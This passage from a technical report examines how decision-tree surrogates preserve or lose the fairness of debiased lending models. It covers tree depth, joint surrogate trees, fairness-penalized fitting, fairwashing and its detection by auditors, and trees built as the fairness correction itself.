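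The answer also depends on how many features T uses. If T used only one, all ten levels of the tree could split on that feature, and the largest error would be about 0.001. A real correction is probably somewhere in between and depends mostly on a few features.

A linear formula needs only six numbers to reproduce this T exactly, and a tree can have formulas in its leaves instead of constants. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms for building surrogates of this kind. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of describing a random forest (a model that combines many trees) on 67 real datasets and 11 simulated settings. They note that trees with constant leaves may need many splits, and that trees with formulas may need fewer.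 For numerical predictions, SLIM, which puts formulas in the leaves, was the best all-round method. Where a plain linear model performed about as well, it was simpler to interpret. If FRAPPÉ's T were linear, a tree with linear leaves wouldn't need any splits.

Adding leaves also doesn't make up for a split rule that wasn't designed for the task. *ShapShift* (2026) uses a surrogate tree to explain why a model's predictions have shifted. Trees grown with a split rule designed for that task left less of the shift unexplained than trees grown with the usual rule, whatever their size. The advantage was moderate on one dataset and very large on another.

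### What if the depth is unlimited?

Without a depth limit, CART can keep splitting until everyone in a leaf has the same correction. T depends only on the features, so people whose corrections differ must also differ in some feature, and the tree can separate them. A fully grown tree with access to all the features therefore reproduces T exactly on the training set. It keeps every flip, and its P-rule on that set equals FRAPPÉ's. Any remaining loss of fairness must arise on new people or from the way the experiment was run.

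A deeper tree would quite likely do worse on new people. Once each leaf holds a single training applicant, a new applicant gets the correction of whichever training applicant is in the same leaf. With 1,276 training people, a balanced tree reaches that point after ten or eleven levels. In the five-feature example, the typical error for new applicants would then be about 0.45, more than the 0.32 in the table, because each leaf's value comes from one person instead of an average over many. With 14,559 training people, the error would be a little under 0.3.

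The bank could reduce this error without collecting new repayment records. It can calculate T for anyone whose features it knows, including past applicants outside the training set and invented ones, and fit the tree to all of them. But the tree would grow with the data, and a tree with thousands of leaves is no easier to read than a neural network.

Di Gennaro and colleagues reported a heavy loss of fairness at every depth, and their chart has a label for unlimited depth. If they calculated the P-rule on test data, a loss at unlimited depth is plausible, but it would be due to a shortage of training data. It could hardly result from keeping the tree readable, since a tree that deep isn't. If they calculated the P-rule on the training data, an unlimited tree shouldn't have lost any fairness, so a loss would suggest something unusual in the set-up, such as an extra stopping rule or a tree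 built without some of the features.

They don't say which people they used. The most useful missing figures are the P-rule and fidelity at each depth, reported separately for training and test data. If the P-rule rose to FRAPPÉ's level on the training data but stayed low on the test data, the tree would need more people to learn from. If it was still low on both at depth 9, the leaves would be too coarse.

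The P-rule doesn't always rise with depth. In the earlier example where averaging created a flip, a tree deep enough to separate the five applicants would undo that flip, and the P-rule would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. A bank that tries several depths therefore can't assume that the deepest tree is the fairest.

### Describing whose decisions changed

A tree can also only describe who was flipped, without making any decisions. Its target is then a yes or no instead of a number.

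Accuracy is a poor measure for this job, because in the bank example a tree that marks nobody as flipped is right for 87.5% of applicants. The F1 score combines precision, the share of marked people who really were flipped, with recall, the share of flipped people whom the tree marks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a tree marks 20 people and 15 of them are flips, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. The tree that marks nobody has an F1 score of 0.

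Di Gennaro and colleagues tested trees of depths 2 to 10 on models with similar fairness and accuracy. At every depth, the trees predicted COMMOD's flips better than FRAPPÉ's. COMMOD also scored higher than AdvDebias, an adversarial method that trains a new model. The results are available only as curves, but the scale for COMPAS stops at about 0.8, so even trees with up to 1,024 leaves must have missed some flips or predicted flips that didn't happen.

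COMMOD's lead is more impressive if it made fewer flips than FRAPPÉ, as it usually did in the main comparison, because a high F1 score is easier to get when there are more flips. Marking everybody as flipped gives an F1 score of 0.33 if 20% of people are flipped, but only 0.18 if 10% are.

RBMD, the 2024 forerunner of COMMOD, gave similar results. Di Gennaro and colleagues compared it with other methods, though not FRAPPÉ, at P-rules between 0.72 and 0.87 and accuracies between 0.67 and 0.73. They found that simpler trees could generally describe its flips. This casts some doubt on their later explanation that COMMOD scores high because of the penalty that keeps its concepts sparse and distinct. RBMD had no such penalty, and its correction was a neural network with two hidden layers. The cause may instead be something the two methods share, such as multiplying the logit or penalizing corrections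 far from 1.

### When can a shallow tree work at all?

Di Gennaro and colleagues based their test on Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, who studied when a decision tree can approximate a yes-or-no target. The answer depends on the target and on the questions that the tree may ask. If the set of possible questions is simple enough, they prove that exactly one of these is true:

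- for some data, no tree can get arbitrarily close to the target, however deep it is;
- a tree can get as close as anyone likes on any data, but the accuracy required puts no limit on the depth it may need;
- one fixed depth is enough for any data and any accuracy.

One of their examples is a disk drawn on a plane. If every split compares a point with a horizontal line, no tree can approximate the disk, because it can't distinguish points at the same height. If the lines can run in any direction, a tree can approximate the disk as closely as required, but it may need more and more splits as the data concentrate around the edge. If a band around the edge contains no data, a fixed depth is enough.

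The boundary of COMMOD's flips is a slanted plane, but an ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) prove that, for any tree size, there are datasets with only two features that a straight line separates perfectly but on which every tree of that size does barely better than guessing. A tree can follow a slanted line only in steps, and most of the data may lie where the steps depart from the line. Together with the theorem by Bressan and colleagues, this implies that a tree can approximate a slanted boundary, but no fixed depth is enough for all data.

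Moshkovitz and colleagues show that an algorithm like CART can reach any chosen accuracy with a tree whose size doesn't depend on the number of features, provided the features have limited ranges and there is a gap between the data and the line. But their upper bound on the tree's size grows very quickly as the gap narrows. A fairness correction may leave little gap, since FRAPPÉ's distance term favours flipping borderline predictions.

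These theorems are about the worst possible data, and Bressan and colleagues deal with whether a good tree exists, not whether CART would find it, so the bank can't use them to choose a depth. But COMMOD's flips might be easier to describe than FRAPPÉ's because, with a logistic regression as the base model and linear corrections, a tree has to approximate only one slanted boundary for COMMOD's flips and two for FRAPPÉ's.

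### One tree for both models

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) proposes the same kind of tree for comparing any two models. It labels each case by whether the models agree, fits a tree to the labels, and turns each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule. However, the rule doesn't explain what either model does with the people the rule covers.

Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, propose a joint surrogate tree, which imitates both models at once. For a base model and a debiased model, their algorithm

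1. collects both models' decisions for the same people;
2. looks for the split that leaves the two sets of decisions least mixed, counting both models equally;
3. repeats this within each part, so that the two surrogates share their upper levels;
4. lets the surrogates divide into separate branches where a single further split could sort either model's decisions perfectly, or where one model already decides the same way for everyone;
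5. lists the places where the two branches give different decisions.

Suppose a shared split picks out applicants who earn less than 30 thousand. The base model rejects all of them, but the debiased model accepts those with more than two years in their job. The joint tree shows that low earners with steady jobs get loans after debiasing, and it also shows what both models do with the other low earners.

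Haldar and colleagues compared a joint surrogate tree with two separately fitted ones on 26 pairs of models from 13 datasets, using trees of depth 6. Describing the differences between the models in a pair took an average of 337 rules with the separate trees and 21 with the joint tree. The joint tree's rules were about as precise, but its recall was 23% lower on average.

Even though the depth was always 6, the joint tree's surrogates agreed with the models they imitated on 49% to 100% of test cases. The table shows five of the pairs.

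| Dataset and models | Cases where the models disagree | Fidelity to each model | Disagreements found | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: neural network, boosted trees | 20% | 100.0%, 96.9% | 88% | 18 |
| Adult: neural network, decision tree | 8% | 91.9%, 98.2% | 16% | 17 |
| Bank marketing: neural network, naive Bayes | 26% | 89.1%, 93.9% | 69% | 34 |
| Home-equity credit: boosted trees, random forest | 17% | 92.8%, 79.6% | 6% | 15 |
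| Waveform: neural network, random forest | 11% | 78.7%, 84.5% | 2% | 9 |

In the second row, both fidelities are above 90%, but the tree found only 16% of the disagreements. The surrogate for the neural network was wrong in 8% of cases, which is as often as the two models disagreed. A bank would have the same trouble with a debiasing method that flips few decisions, because the surrogates' errors could easily outnumber the flips.

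Haldar and colleagues also varied the depth from 3 to 10, and F1 scores typically rose with depth. When the models disagreed on few cases, shallow trees fitted directly to the disagreements often found almost none of them, although the joint trees did find some. Using separate surrogates produced thousands of rules on several datasets, while the joint tree almost always needed fewer than 50.

Splitting further only where the two surrogates disagreed raised precision by 11% on average, to a higher level than adding a seventh level everywhere did. It also needed fewer rules, 29 on average instead of 41. But recall fell by 15%, so this approach suits readers who would rather miss some differences than read about false ones.

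Their case study examined an advertising model that had been debiased because it predicted too many sales among people who didn't own their homes. The joint tree showed that, for people in this group who were younger than 25 or older than 34, the debiased model predicted sales where the original hadn't. A single fairness figure for the whole group could easily have hidden this.

### How much of the tree will anyone read?

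The right depth depends partly on who is reading the tree. An applicant needs only one path, which at depth 9 has at most nine conditions. Several may concern the same feature and combine into one range, such as an income between 20 and 30 thousand. An auditor who wants to know what the whole tree does may have to read 512 paths. With the smaller Law School dataset, a full tree of that depth would have only two or three people from the training data in each leaf, so many of the rules would describe individuals rather than groups.

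Auditors who read only the top few levels of a surrogate tree can miss discrimination, because the most important splits do not always come first. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, prove that in a simplified lending example the split on group membership can end up below the levels that a shallow surrogate shows, even if the model refuses everyone in one group. A dishonest lender could exploit this, but it can also happen unintentionally, for instance when a model trained on poor data disadvantages only part of a group.

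A deeper tree might include the missing split, but a reader could still assume the split hardly matters because it sits low in the tree. Comparing acceptance rates between groups is a more reliable check. Wilhelm and Zweig point out that this comparison immediately reveals a model that refuses an entire group, though discrimination against part of a group is harder to detect in the data as well.

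## Can a surrogate be fitted to preserve fairness?

A deeper tree still minimises squared error, which takes no account of groups or decisions. A bank that wants a readable tree to keep the fairness of its debiased model can instead change what the fitting procedure minimises. Researchers have tried some such changes on surrogates for whole models, but apparently no one has published a test on a tree that replaces a fairness correction.

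### Penalizing the mismatch

Dai and colleagues suggest penalizing any difference between the surrogate's fairness and the model's. They start from LIME, whose surrogate g for a model f near a person x minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L is the surrogate's error, π_x limits it to cases near x, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. Their version minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + λ₁ × Ω(g) + λ₂ × |DP(f) − DP(g)|

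where DP is the demographic parity gap. The penalty rises whether the surrogate looks less fair than the model or fairer.

They tried this on COMPAS with a three-layer neural network and compared it with ordinary LIME, varying the number of artificial cases that LIME creates around each person. They call the results promising, but show only curves of the fairness mismatch, the quantity that the new objective penalizes. They don't report how much fidelity the surrogates lost, and they describe the proposal as a "provocation" to start a discussion.

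For a tree that replaces FRAPPÉ's correction, the bank could minimise

(squared error of the tree) + λ × |parity gap of the debiased model − parity gap with the tree|

The bank could calculate both gaps on real applicants, whereas LIME's neighbourhoods consist of invented ones. But CART chooses each split using only one part of the data, while the parity gap depends on all the leaves together. To get round this, the bank could let CART grow the tree as usual and then adjust the leaf values. The squared error would have to stay in the formula, because a tree can match the model's parity gap and still give many people the wrong decision.

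### Changing the weights or the target

A developer can also leave out the penalty and change which errors are weighted most heavily. The earlier leaf shows how much this can help. It holds five applicants from group A, with base logits of −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −1.0, and FRAPPÉ flips the decisions for the first three.

| How the bank chooses the leaf's value | Value | Flips kept, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
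| Plain average of the corrections | 0.34 | 1 |
| Average with extra weight for group A | 0.34 | 1 |
| Average with each applicant weighted by 1/(distance of the debiased logit from zero) | 0.47 | 2 |
| Value that best reproduces the debiased model's decisions | anything between 0.6 and 0.8 | 3 |

Giving group A extra weight has no effect here because everyone in the leaf belongs to group A. Weighting by closeness to the threshold helps, but however steep the weights are, the average correction can't rise above 0.5, the mean for the three flipped applicants, and the applicant at −0.6 needs more than 0.5.

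Fitting the decisions works best in this leaf. Adding a value v to everyone's base logit accepts all those whose base logit is above −v, so choosing v for each leaf sets a separate cut-off on the base model's score. The bank could try every cut-off and keep the one that reproduces the most decisions, or the one that accepts the right number of people from each group. The second option would need sensitive attributes, but only while fitting the tree. A leaf value of 0.7 would no longer be the average size of FRAPPÉ's correction, but that hardly matters if the tree has replaced FRAPPÉ.

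None of this separates two groups that share a leaf. In the earlier mixed leaf, where 20% of the applicants belong to group A, the corrections of +0.5 for group A and −0.5 for group B average −0.3. Giving group A four times the weight of group B raises the average to 0, so the base model's decisions don't change. Group A, with base logits of −0.3, gets loans only if its weight is more than 16 times group B's, and then the tree also accepts everyone in group B, whom FRAPPÉ refuses. The tree needs another split to reproduce FRAPPÉ's decisions for both groups.

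Balagopalan and colleagues tried group weights, which mostly failed to narrow the fidelity gaps of trees. Wang, Jiao and Wang's threshold-aware trees made only slightly fewer errors than CART in tasks without a fairness correction. Weighting by closeness to the threshold and choosing leaf values based on decisions appear to be untested as ways to preserve fairness in a surrogate.

### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

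A simpler approach is to bar the surrogate from using the sensitive attribute. Sabbatini and Calegari (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Knowledge Distillation via Symbolic Knowledge Extractors*, tried this with four symbolic knowledge extraction methods, which turn a trained model into rules that people can read. One was CART, and the other three produce rules for box-shaped regions of the data. Sabbatini and Calegari exclude the attribute while building the rules because deleting conditions afterwards can produce contradictions. If one rule predicts a high income for educated men and another a low income for educated women, removing sex from both leaves opposite predictions for the same people.

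The researchers trained four models on the Adult dataset. They used four methods to extract an ordinary and a restricted surrogate from each model, for a total of 32 surrogates. The table shows the CART trees. The P-rule compares women's rate of high-income predictions with men's.

| Model | P-rule of the model | P-rule of the ordinary tree | P-rule of the restricted tree | Accuracy, ordinary and restricted |
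|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.81, 0.79 |

Across all four methods, the restricted surrogates had P-rules between 0.52 and 0.77, so none reached 0.80. Sabbatini and Calegari attribute the remaining disparity to features correlated with sex. Changing a person's recorded sex altered 32% to 46% of the models' predictions but none of the restricted surrogates', because their rules don't mention sex.

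Removing sex can hardly explain why the P-rule for the random forest rose from 0.41 to 0.77, because changing the recorded sex didn't alter any of the ordinary tree's predictions either. The researchers seem to have excluded race too, which may be part of the reason. For the nearest-neighbour model, a chart of the restricted tree shows high-income predictions for 42% of men and 38% of women, which gives a P-rule of about 0.90 instead of the 0.71 in their results. The restricted surrogates' accuracy, between 0.77 and 0.80, is only slightly higher than the 0.76 or so that would come from predicting a low income for everyone in Adult. In a control experiment on loan data, the ordinary and restricted versions gave identical results, but the researchers hadn't excluded any attributes there.

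This method wouldn't help the bank with FRAPPÉ, since neither the correction nor the tree uses the sensitive attribute. It also doesn't preserve a model's fairness. The restricted tree for the random forest has a P-rule of 0.77, while the forest's is 0.20. If the tree replaced the forest, women would get far more high-income predictions, but the tree would be a very inaccurate description of the forest. Sabbatini and Calegari report accuracy but not fidelity, though they acknowledge that fidelity may fall when the rules reverse unfair decisions.

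### Surrogates that make a model look fair

A company can use the same techniques to mislead. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. The company keeps its unfair model and shows the auditor a surrogate that agrees with the model on most cases but treats the groups more equally. Wilhelm and Zweig describe a different trick, in which the company hides a discriminatory split low in the tree.

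To show that fairwashing is feasible, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program called LaundryML. It searches for rule lists, which are if-then rules that apply in order until one fits, and minimises

(1 − β) × (disagreement with the model) + β × (parity gap of the rule list) + λ × (number of rules)

Unlike the term in Dai and colleagues' formula, this parity term penalizes the surrogate's own gap regardless of the model's gap, so a larger β makes the explanation look fairer without changing the model.

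The unfair models were random forests, and LaundryML listed 50 candidate rule lists for each of 12 settings per dataset. The selected rule list was the one with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the forest's parity gap. On Adult, the gap was 0.13 for the forest and 0.058 for the selected list, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. On COMPAS, the gap was 0.17 for the forest and 0.080 for the list, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which would probably make an auditor suspicious.

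They also produced explanations for individuals, including 2,634 women in Adult whom the forest had rejected. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same decision as the forest and had no parity gap among people similar to her. This is easier than it sounds, because a rule that rejects everybody meets both conditions.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) extended the experiment to decision tree and logistic regression surrogates, and covered four types of model, four datasets and four fairness measures. The table gives the lowest average fidelity, over all the models and measures, for surrogates half as unfair as the model they explained.

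| Dataset | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 88.9% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| COMPAS | 87.1% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| Credit card default | 95.0% | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| Bank marketing | 96.3% | 96.3% | 92.8% |

For decision trees, halving the unfairness lowered fidelity by at most 2% on three of the datasets and by up to 8% on COMPAS, compared with trees fitted without a fairness limit. The credit card result is the least surprising, because those models had parity gaps of only 0.02 or 0.03 to begin with. The fairwashed surrogates also worked on people whose data was not used in the fitting, and some also worked for a different model trained on the same data.

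Requiring higher fidelity wouldn't prevent this. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so a surrogate could hide the random forest's whole gap of 0.13 by accepting another 13% of the women. That would change about 4% of all decisions and leave fidelity at nearly 96%. A surrogate that doesn't hide the gap could easily have lower fidelity than that.

### Can an auditor detect fairwashing?

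Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, argue that a surrogate should reproduce a model's unfairness as well as its decisions. They looked at two error rates in each group. T is the share of the model's acceptances that the surrogate also accepts, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate accepts. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

surrogate's parity gap = (T − F) × model's parity gap

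With T at 0.9 and F at 0.1, a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.24, so even a surrogate that isn't designed to mislead can make a model look fairer than it is. From this they conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate completely when the model is unfair, but the conclusion holds only for imperfect surrogates with equal error rates in the two groups. Suppose a surrogate for the bank's base model wrongly accepts five people and wrongly refuses five in each group. The bank's acceptances stay at 30 and 60, so the gap stays at 0.30.

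According to the formula, if a debiased model has no parity gap, a surrogate with the same T and the same F in both groups has none either, however many errors it makes. Equal fidelity doesn't guarantee this, so it would be better to penalize differences in T and F when fitting a surrogate. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.1 in both groups, the bank's acceptances would go from 45 and 50 to 46 and 50, and its P-rule would rise from 0.90 to 0.92.

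Shamsabadi and colleagues use the error rates to detect fairwashing instead. Their program, FRAUD-Detect, calculates them for each group and uses the KL divergence to measure how far apart the groups are. If the result is above a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. They write that halving the parity gap of a tree that imitated a random forest on COMPAS quadrupled the divergence. Their averages for that combination show a smaller change, from 0.149 at 5% fairwashing to 0.227 at 50%, with standard deviations of 0.040 and 0.095. On the bank marketing data, the averages are 0.048 and 0.054. Values this close together would be hard to separate reliably with a threshold.

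They also considered a company that knows about the test and tries to pass it. For a COMPAS model with a parity gap of 0.214, the company could present a logistic regression with no gap if the threshold was 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest gap it could present to 0.107, which still hid half of the unfairness. Similar surrogates with only 5% fairwashing had an average divergence of 0.101, so the stricter threshold would also flag around half of them.

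The auditor in this scenario already has the model's decisions for the people who complained, and can compare the groups' acceptance rates without a surrogate. The comparison would show whether the model treated these people unequally, but not whether the company had manipulated its explanation. People who complain may also differ from applicants as a whole.

### Matching the model's unfairness or reducing it

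A surrogate that describes a model should have the same parity gap as the model, even if the gap is large. If the bank published a tree with no gap as a description of its base model, whose gap is 0.30, the tree would understate the gap by 0.30, however the bank had produced it. A penalty like Dai and colleagues' treats this understatement as an error, whereas LaundryML's rewards it.

If the tree makes the decisions, its gap is the one applicants face, and making it smaller than the old model's is not deceptive. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020) do this openly in *Augmented Fairness*. Their method looks for the kinds of cases in which a decision-maker, who may be a person, is biased, and replaces the decisions in those cases with a few short rules. They train the rules for both predictive performance and fairness, without requiring them to agree with the biased decisions they replace, and call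 the result a "fair surrogate".

A tree trained this way is closer to a correction designed to be readable from the start, and no longer an explanation of FRAPPÉ added afterwards. The bank also needs to check the accuracy of the tree's decisions, because fidelity to the old model no longer measures what the bank wants.

For a debiased model, the two aims are nearly the same. The bank's debiased model has a gap of 0.05, so a tree with no gap would misstate the model's fairness by only 0.05. A bank could therefore fit one tree with a fairness penalty and use it either way with little risk of fairwashing, but it would have to remain clear about which model makes the decisions. An applicant who can see the tree and the base model's score can check whether the tree's decision matches the bank's. At a fidelity of 90.8%, as in the Adult example, about one person in eleven would find a discrepancy.

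### Does limited access rule out certification?

The May 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes the stronger claim that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" if they can only give a model inputs and observe its outputs. Procedural fairness concerns how a model reaches its decisions. The survey defines explanations as fair if people who are alike in every relevant feature get the same distribution of explanations, regardless of group.

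Its proof sketch uses a hypothetical model that treats real applicants unfairly but behaves like a fair model on the cases the explanation method queries it with. The method receives the same outputs as it would from the fair model, so it produces the same explanations.

This is a weakness of methods such as LIME, because a model may be able to detect their artificial cases. But the argument doesn't cover a method that uses only real applicants and the decisions they received, because the disguised model has to be unfair to those people. The proof also conflicts with the survey's definition, which bases fairness on the explanations. Since the proof makes the two models' explanations identical, both models should count as fair, or neither should. The sketch therefore doesn't prove the proposition as stated, but it does show that identical explanations can hide different treatment of real applicants,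 which is a good reason not to rely on explanations alone.

The survey also argues that, because each person in the data belongs to only one group, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had belonged to the other. An auditor who can query a model can change the recorded sex and compare the outputs, as Sabbatini and Calegari did. But if sex has also affected someone's occupation or working hours, changing only that entry doesn't show the full effect of sex.

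Even if both arguments hold, an auditor can still measure the P-rule, because it requires only a count of real decisions in each group. The survey itself treats fair outcomes and fair explanations as separate matters. With 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from each group and acceptance rates near 50%, an auditor can estimate the parity gap to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

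The decisions have to be the ones customers actually received. A company that supplies them for an audit can send different answers. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) cites earlier work which found that a sufficiently flexible model can always be manipulated without the auditor detecting it, even if the auditor knows what type of model it is. The paper proposes an audit that draws on two sources instead. For a bank, the loans it actually made would be an obvious source to compare with its answers, provided the auditor can also find out who was refused.

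## Do models and corrections built to be interpretable keep fairness better?

A bank can train a correction that people can read directly, instead of approximating one afterwards with a surrogate. The fairness objective then applies to the same formula or tree that the auditor gets. This avoids the main weakness of a surrogate, but a readable correction can still lose fairness in other ways, and it may explain less than it seems to.

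### The case for building readability in

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She argued that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which. Rudin also argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful, such as income and years in a job.

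Di Gennaro and colleagues cite this paper in support of COMMOD, along with a 2018 paper by David Alvarez Melis and Tommi Jaakkola on self-explaining neural networks. For a fairness correction, the argument is that CART minimises squared error, so losing a flip adds no extra penalty, whereas COMMOD's training penalises an r that leaves a gap between the groups.

COMMOD's training also uses records of who repaid. A tree too small to keep all of FRAPPÉ's flips should ideally keep those of applicants who are likely to repay. But a tree fitted to T has no information about repayment, so it may keep others instead.

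But training for fairness can't make up for a model that is too simple in form. In the earlier invented example, each of ten yes-or-no features applied to 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose the base model refuses everyone, and the bank wants a correction that accepts a much larger share of A than of B. A linear formula can accept everyone to whom at least six features apply, which is 63% of A and 17% of B, a difference of 47 percentage points. However the bank trains a tree, the largest difference it can produce is 20 points at depth 2, 30 at depth 3 and 37 at depth 5. A tree of depth 9 can match the formula's 47 points, but it may need hundreds of leaves.

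### A tree trained as the correction

The experiment with FRAPPÉ and CART couldn't show whether the problem was the tree or the fact that it came afterwards. The two don't have to go together. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, train a decision tree as the correction itself. If f(x) is the base model's probability and α(x) is the value of the leaf that a person falls into, the new probability is

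g(x) = f(x)^α(x) / (f(x)^α(x) + (1 − f(x))^α(x))

The logit of g(x) is α(x) times the base logit, so this is COMMOD's formula with a tree in place of the linear r. As with r, only a negative leaf value reverses the base model's decisions. Soen and colleagues addressed interpretability directly in the updating process, with explainability as one of their stated aims. Three years later, Di Gennaro and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

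Their algorithm, TopDown, works much like CART but with a different target. It

1. limits the base model's logits to the range from −B to B;
2. starts with a tree that splits on the sensitive attribute;
3. takes the leaf with the most people and finds the split that most reduces an entropy, which is low when the base model is consistently right or consistently wrong within each leaf;
4. repeats this until it reaches a stopping rule;
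5. gives each leaf its value.

The value depends on e, the average of y × (base logit)/B over the people in the leaf, where y is +1 for someone who repaid and −1 for someone who defaulted. If the base model is confident and right about them, e is close to 1. If it is more often wrong than right, counting confident predictions more heavily, e is negative. The leaf's value is then

α = (1/B) × log((1 + e)/(1 − e))

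For example, suppose B = 1 and a leaf has ten applicants, all refused with a base logit of −0.5. If eight of the ten in fact repaid, e is −0.3 and α is about −0.62. The new logit for all ten is +0.31, so they all get loans. If only three repaid, e is +0.2, α is about 0.41 and the new logit is −0.20, so all ten are still refused.

The choice of people and target probabilities in steps 3 and 5 determines which kind of fairness TopDown improves. To help the group for which the model predicts worst, TopDown uses only that group and its actual outcomes. For equality of opportunity, it uses the good payers in the group whose good payers get loans least often, and it raises the target probabilities of doubtful cases to just above 0.5. Soen and colleagues also give a version for demographic parity.

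### What the guarantees cover

Soen and colleagues prove several results about their trees, but they are less reassuring for a bank than they may sound.

The first is about size. If every split does better than a random one by some margin γ, a tree can bring the prediction loss below any chosen ε with

(1/ε)^(c × log(1/ε)/γ²)

leaves, where c is a constant. This number grows very quickly as ε shrinks, so a tree with a small guaranteed loss may be far too large to read. The loss also can't approach zero if some people's repayment is unpredictable, so the assumption about the splits has to fail at some point.

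For equality of opportunity, the gap between two groups is provably at most ε once the loss is within ε⁴/2 of its lowest possible value. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 this way requires a loss within about 0.000003 of that minimum. A bank is unlikely to verify this on real data and would do better to measure the gap directly.

The new probabilities are also guaranteed to stay close to the old ones when B is at most 3 and every α is within 1/B of 1. With B = 3, α must lie between 2/3 and 4/3, and the KL divergence is then at most 0.075. But no α in that range is negative, so no decision flips at the threshold of 0.5, and the P-rule doesn't change. The same is true for any B above 1. The guarantee could still matter to a bank that sets interest rates from the probabilities, but it doesn't cover any correction that changes who gets a loan.

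Applying one correction and then another is the same as multiplying their leaf values. This simpler result may be more useful in practice, because a bank that corrects its model twice can still work out the combined effect, and it can undo a correction by applying 1/α, as long as α isn't zero.

### How well did the tree work?

In a toy hiring example, 70% of applicants in every age group were suitable, but the base model's predictions depended on age and on an irrelevant feature. A small tree reduced the log-loss for the worse-served age group from 1.09 to 0.62. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.61, because the outcomes were random.

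In their main experiment, Soen and colleagues predicted Californians' incomes from 2015 census survey data. The groups were people on either side of age 25, and the base model was a random forest of 50 trees. TopDown ran for 32 rounds, which would produce a tree with a few dozen leaves.

The results depended on the fairness measure. TopDown improved predictions for the worse-served group more than a method that trained a new model for that purpose, although that method sometimes did better with three age groups. For equality of opportunity, the version of TopDown with smaller corrections was the fairest method tested, but its competitor tended to be more accurate. A version with larger corrections did worse on both fairness and accuracy.

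For demographic parity, TopDown could match the fairness of other methods but lost substantial accuracy. Soen and colleagues attribute the loss to a simple choice of targets that could lead to harsh corrections. They describe parity in terms of the groups' average predicted probabilities, which can be equal even if the acceptance rates differ. They also report failures on German Credit, a dataset of only 1,000 people.

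So a tree can serve as the correction itself, and it did well for two of the three measures. The experiment didn't measure how much fairness a bank gains by training the tree as the correction instead of fitting it afterwards, because none of the five baselines was a tree fitted to an existing correction.

The default tree also requires each applicant's group. If the bank doesn't have this, Soen and colleagues suggest growing a tree that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features and using it for the top splits. They warn that this may not be appropriate in every field. A lender that did this would in effect publish a chart sorting applicants by likely race. FRAPPÉ's T also relies on features correlated with group membership, but this is much harder to see in a neural network.

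### The price of a readable model

Rudin advised making the whole model interpretable, not only the fairness correction. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy is lost by doing this. Its method, FairOCT, looks for the most accurate tree of a given depth that satisfies a fairness limit. For demographic parity, the acceptance rates of any two groups may differ by at most δ. CART chooses one split at a time, but FairOCT chooses all the splits and leaf decisions together in a single optimization problem, so it can impose a limit that depends on the whole tree. A minimum P-rule could be set in the same way, for example by requiring a bank to accept group A at a rate at least 0.8 times group B's.

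Jo and colleagues compared FairOCT trees of depth 1 to 3 with more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks, debiased by other methods. They used the COMPAS, Adult and German Credit datasets. At the same level of disparity, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees on new data. On German Credit, one debiased random forest was about 6 points more accurate than a FairOCT tree of depth 2, and on COMPAS a neural network was about 3 points more accurate.

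The measured gap between FairOCT and the complex models may be a little too large. Optimization of the depth-3 trees generally didn't finish within the three-hour limit, and the trees for Adult were trained on data from only 2,700 people. The comparison also favours the complex models because it uses whichever one did best on the test data, so some of their lead may be luck.

However, the 4.2 points cover only disparity levels that both kinds of model reached. FairOCT often reached disparities below 0.05, while the other methods rarely did. Jo and colleagues attribute this to FairOCT's explicit limit on disparity, δ, since the other methods have settings that influence disparity without limiting it. So the advantage probably comes from how they trained the trees, not from the trees' simplicity. Parity alone is also easy to reach, because a tree that gives everyone the same prediction has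 no disparity. On COMPAS, FairOCT's accuracy went as low as 0.55, which is hardly better than predicting that nobody will reoffend.

FairOCT limits disparity on the training data, so the disparity on new applicants can be larger. But because the fairness limit is fixed, keeping the model simple mostly reduces accuracy rather than fairness. With a surrogate fitted by squared error, nobody decides in advance which of the two will be reduced.

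A bank may be able to avoid much of the 4.2 points by making only the correction simple, as Ţifrea and colleagues did with a linear T on top of a neural network.

Jo and colleagues also propose measuring complexity across different kinds of model by the smallest number of parameters needed to make a prediction.

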